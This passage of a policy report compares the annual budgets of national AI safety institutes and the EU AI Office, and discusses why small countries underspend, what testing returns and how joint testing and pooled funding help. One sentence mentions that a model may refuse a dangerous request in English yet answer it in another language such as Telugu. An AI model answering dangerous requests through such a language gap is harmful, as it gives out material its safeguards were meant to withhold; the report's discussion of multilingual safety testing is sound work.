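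Canada has put more money into AI safety outside its institute. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports a C$150 million investment in LawZero, a Montreal organisation that develops safe AI, alongside €100 million from Germany. The Canadian contribution is three times the institute's original budget. It pays for building a safer kind of system rather than testing other companies' models, so it does not belong in a comparison of institutes. But the institute's budget alone understates Canada's spending on AI safety.

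### Singapore

Singapore designated an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre is funded by a S$50 million grant that began on 1 October 2022, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. The Edge Markets reported the sum as a five-year investment, which averages S$10 million a year.

The grant predates the institute. Besides AI safety, it pays for research on other technologies that let people trust digital services, a place for businesses to test ways of sharing data, and the training of 100 researchers. No published breakdown seems to separate the AI work, so S$10 million is the most the institute could receive from this grant.

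If the grant lasts exactly five years, it ends in September 2027. The national AI research plan, worth more than S$1 billion from 2025 to 2030, is a likely source of new money. CNA's *Singapore to invest more than S$1 billion in national AI research plan* (2026) lists responsible AI among the subjects of the plan's research centres but gives no separate sum for it.

### The European Union

The EU AI Office started with €46.5 million, which the European Commission took from existing budgets, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) found no stated period for this money and assumed it would cover five years, which works out to €9.3 million a year.

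The office almost certainly costs more than €9.3 million now. It has more than 140 employees, so that amount would come to about €66,000 per employee, with nothing left for computing or contracts.

Most of those employees do not test models. The European Commission lists six units, including one for regulation and compliance and one for excellence in AI and robotics. The AI safety unit is the closest equivalent to a national institute. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in July. At the American rate of about $350,000 per employee, 40 people would cost $14 million a year. Commission pay may be lower, but $14 million is probably a better guide to the cost of the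 EU's testing than a fifth of the initial budget.

The safety and compliance units together had 71 staff in August 2026, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, though Fortune (2026) put the increase at 38. People who want a stronger office have mostly asked for more staff rather than more money. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The new posts would bring those two units to a little over half of Voss's figure.

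### Japan, South Korea, France and India

Japan's institute is part of a government IT agency, and South Korea's is part of a state-funded electronics research institute. In France, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory LNE share the work. Much of the cost of these institutes may be in their hosts' accounts. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations listed the Japanese and French budgets as unclear and left South Korea out because the government had announced too little. India announced its institute in January 2025, too late to be included in that overview.

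CSIS, which spoke to officials, reported in late 2024 that most budgets in the international network were around $10 million a year and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. These figures show the rough scale but are too vague to fill a table row for any of the four countries.

### The budgets side by side

The table converts amounts to US dollars at $1.34 per pound, $1.18 per euro, $0.79 per Singapore dollar, $0.72 per Canadian dollar and $0.70 per Australian dollar. These rates date from different months between 2024 and 2026, so small differences in the dollar column mean little.

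| Institute | Annual allocation | US dollars | Per resident | Share of GDP, parts per million | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £60m | $80m | $1.17 | 20 | planned, 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| Britain with October's £120m | £90m | $121m | $1.75 | 30 | announced; assumes the money arrives by March 2030 |
| EU AI Office | €9.3m | $11m | 2 cents | 0.5 | initial budget; assumes five years |
| United States | $10m | $10m | 3 cents | 0.3 | allocated for 2026 |
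| Singapore | S$10m | $7.9m | $1.29 | 13 | allocated; covers all digital trust work |
| Canada | C$10m | $7.2m | 17 cents | 3.1 | allocated, 2024–25 to 2028–29 |
| Canada with June's C$50m | C$20m | $14m | 35 cents | 6.3 | announced; assumes five years |
| Australia | A$7.5m | $5.2m | 19 cents | 2.7 | allocated, average of first four years |

*Population and GDP are rounded figures for about 2025.*

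Canada's first row is based on C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. At 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, that is US$7.2 million a year, or 17 US cents for each of Canada's 41.5 million residents. The annual amount is 3.1 millionths of Canada's GDP of about C$3.2 trillion.

Britain comes first in dollars and as a share of GDP. Singapore overtakes it per resident only if October's £120 million is left out and at least about nine tenths of Singapore's grant goes to AI safety. Canada is ahead of Australia in dollars and slightly ahead as a share of GDP, but slightly behind per resident. Using Australia's 2026–27 budget of A$10.5 million instead of its average would put Australia ahead on all three measures.

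The EU and the United States fall furthest in the rankings when funding is adjusted for population or GDP. On the original allocations, the EU is second in dollars, last per resident and fifth as a share of GDP, while the United States is third in dollars, fifth per resident and last as a share of GDP. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained that America had announced the least money of five funders. This was true of the totals, but they covered one year of American funding and several years of funding elsewhere. The group conceded that yearly figures would put the United States in the middle. The GDP column better supports its broader point that the country with the largest AI industry spends little on its institute.

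The EU's funding is tiny per resident and as a share of GDP, but its member states can also fund their own institutes, as France does. Using the $14 million staff estimate instead of the €9.3 million would raise the EU figure to about 3 cents per resident, the same as the United States.

### Why a country might spend little

A finance minister in a small country could reasonably object to all of these budgets because, if an institute makes a global catastrophe less likely, everyone in the world is safer but only one country's taxpayers pay for it. Judith Chevalier raised the same objection to Charles Jones's calculation for the United States, and it is stronger for a country with fewer people.

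A hypothetical country with 0.5% of the world's population, about Canada's share, is the first to set up an institute. When its budget is *x* million dollars a year, the next dollar buys safety worth 400/*x* dollars to the world. Everyone benefits equally, so 0.5% of that value goes to the country's own citizens.

| Annual budget | What the next dollar is worth to the world | What it is worth to the country |
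|---|---|---|
| $1m | $400 | $2.00 |
| $2m | $200 | $1.00 |
| $10m | $40 | 20 cents |
| $100m | $4 | 2 cents |
| $400m | $1 | half a cent |

If the government counts only its own citizens, it should spend $2 million, the point where another dollar brings them a dollar's worth of safety. The best budget for the world is $400 million. The increase would cost $398 million and bring the world about $2.1 billion in benefits, including $11 million for the country's own citizens.

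The gap between the two answers depends on how quickly extra money loses its effect. If the next dollar were instead worth 20/√*x* dollars, the best budget for the world would still be $400 million, but the country on its own would spend only $10,000. Nobody knows which curve is more accurate.

The small country has even less reason to spend when other countries already do. On the first curve, once Britain spends $80 million, another dollar is worth $5 to the world but only 2.5 cents to the small country. The small country would therefore gain most by spending nothing and using the British reports.

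This explains well why governments together may spend too little, but it is a poor guide to which governments spend more. A country with more people keeps more of the benefit, so on the first curve the United States, with about 4% of the world's population, would stop at $17 million and Britain at $3.4 million. Yet Britain plans to spend eight times as much as the United States. Most of that difference must have another cause, and the history of CAISI's budget suggests domestic politics.

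Counting only citizens doesn't necessarily lead to a tiny budget either. If Canada valued preventing a death at US$10 million, as Jones does for Americans, its original US$7.2 million a year would break even if it lowered each Canadian's yearly risk of dying by about 1 in 58 million. A more serious doubt is whether an institute in Ottawa can lower the risk at all when the company that has to act on its findings is in California.

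### Reasons to pay anyway

Research on local risks mostly helps the country that pays for it, so the argument about shared benefits barely applies. Canada's institute funds work on AI-generated material in the courts and on models that treat speakers of minority dialects worse. Singapore looks for failures that appear only outside English. Such research also does little to prevent catastrophe, except when it finds that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language, such as Telugu. Anyone with translation software can exploit that gap.

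A capable institute may also gain access to models. Some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. The EU spends very little per resident but has the strongest claim to access, because the AI Act has let it demand access to leading models since 2 August 2026. That power comes from the law and a market of 450 million people, so a small country cannot get it by spending more on testing. Canada's institute has a more modest arrangement, an agreement on research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian developer.

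The third return is influence over standards. CSIS recommends that members of the international network get a say in proportion to the time, money and expertise they contribute. Under such a rule, a country that only reads other countries' reports would have no say in how those countries test. A small contributor would have little say, but it would still benefit if companies could meet one standard instead of ten.

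### What joint testing saves

Small institutes can avoid some of the cost by dividing up the languages and risks they test. Singapore and Britain led tests of how models perform in different languages, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Singapore has also worked with Japan on translating safety tests, with Canada on whether AI models that grade answers are consistent across languages, and with South Korea on whether agents leak data during routine tasks.

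The exercises show that institutes can share work, but the Canadian and Singaporean descriptions of them contain no estimate of the money saved. If, for example, a test takes one person five months to build and five institutes share the job equally, each does one month's work instead of five. Sharing then saves money as long as coordination takes each institute less than four months of one person's time. That is easy for a large test, but meetings and translation could use up the whole saving on a small one. CSIS also warns that admitting members with little expertise raises the cost of working together.

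Sharing would also ease the competition for staff. Transformer found that at least two people left the EU AI Office for the British institute in 2025, which moved expertise without adding to the total. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). Secret information limits this cooperation, although the two countries plan to use existing intelligence channels for sensitive reports.

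Governments can pool money as well as work. In 2025 Canada's institute contributed C$1 million to Britain's Alignment Project, which then had C$29 million from all its backers, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada partners with United Kingdom* (2025). Canada paid about 3% of the cost of research that could benefit everyone, though a government that cared only about its own benefit might have let the others pay.

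A binding agreement would deal with the problem more directly. In the example above, if every country contributed to a common $400 million budget in proportion to its population, the country with 0.5% of the world's people would pay $2 million, the same as it would have spent alone, and get 200 times as much testing. Canada is promoting a global technology stability board, modelled on the body that monitors the world's financial system, and its November budget proposed to explore the idea. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU supports a separate initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

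The hard part would be agreeing on a formula for dividing the $400 million among countries. If contributions were based on population, India would owe about $70 million, which it would be unlikely to accept. If they were based on GDP, the United States would owe roughly a quarter, or $100 million. That is ten times what it gives CAISI, and the US government opposes international regulation of AI.
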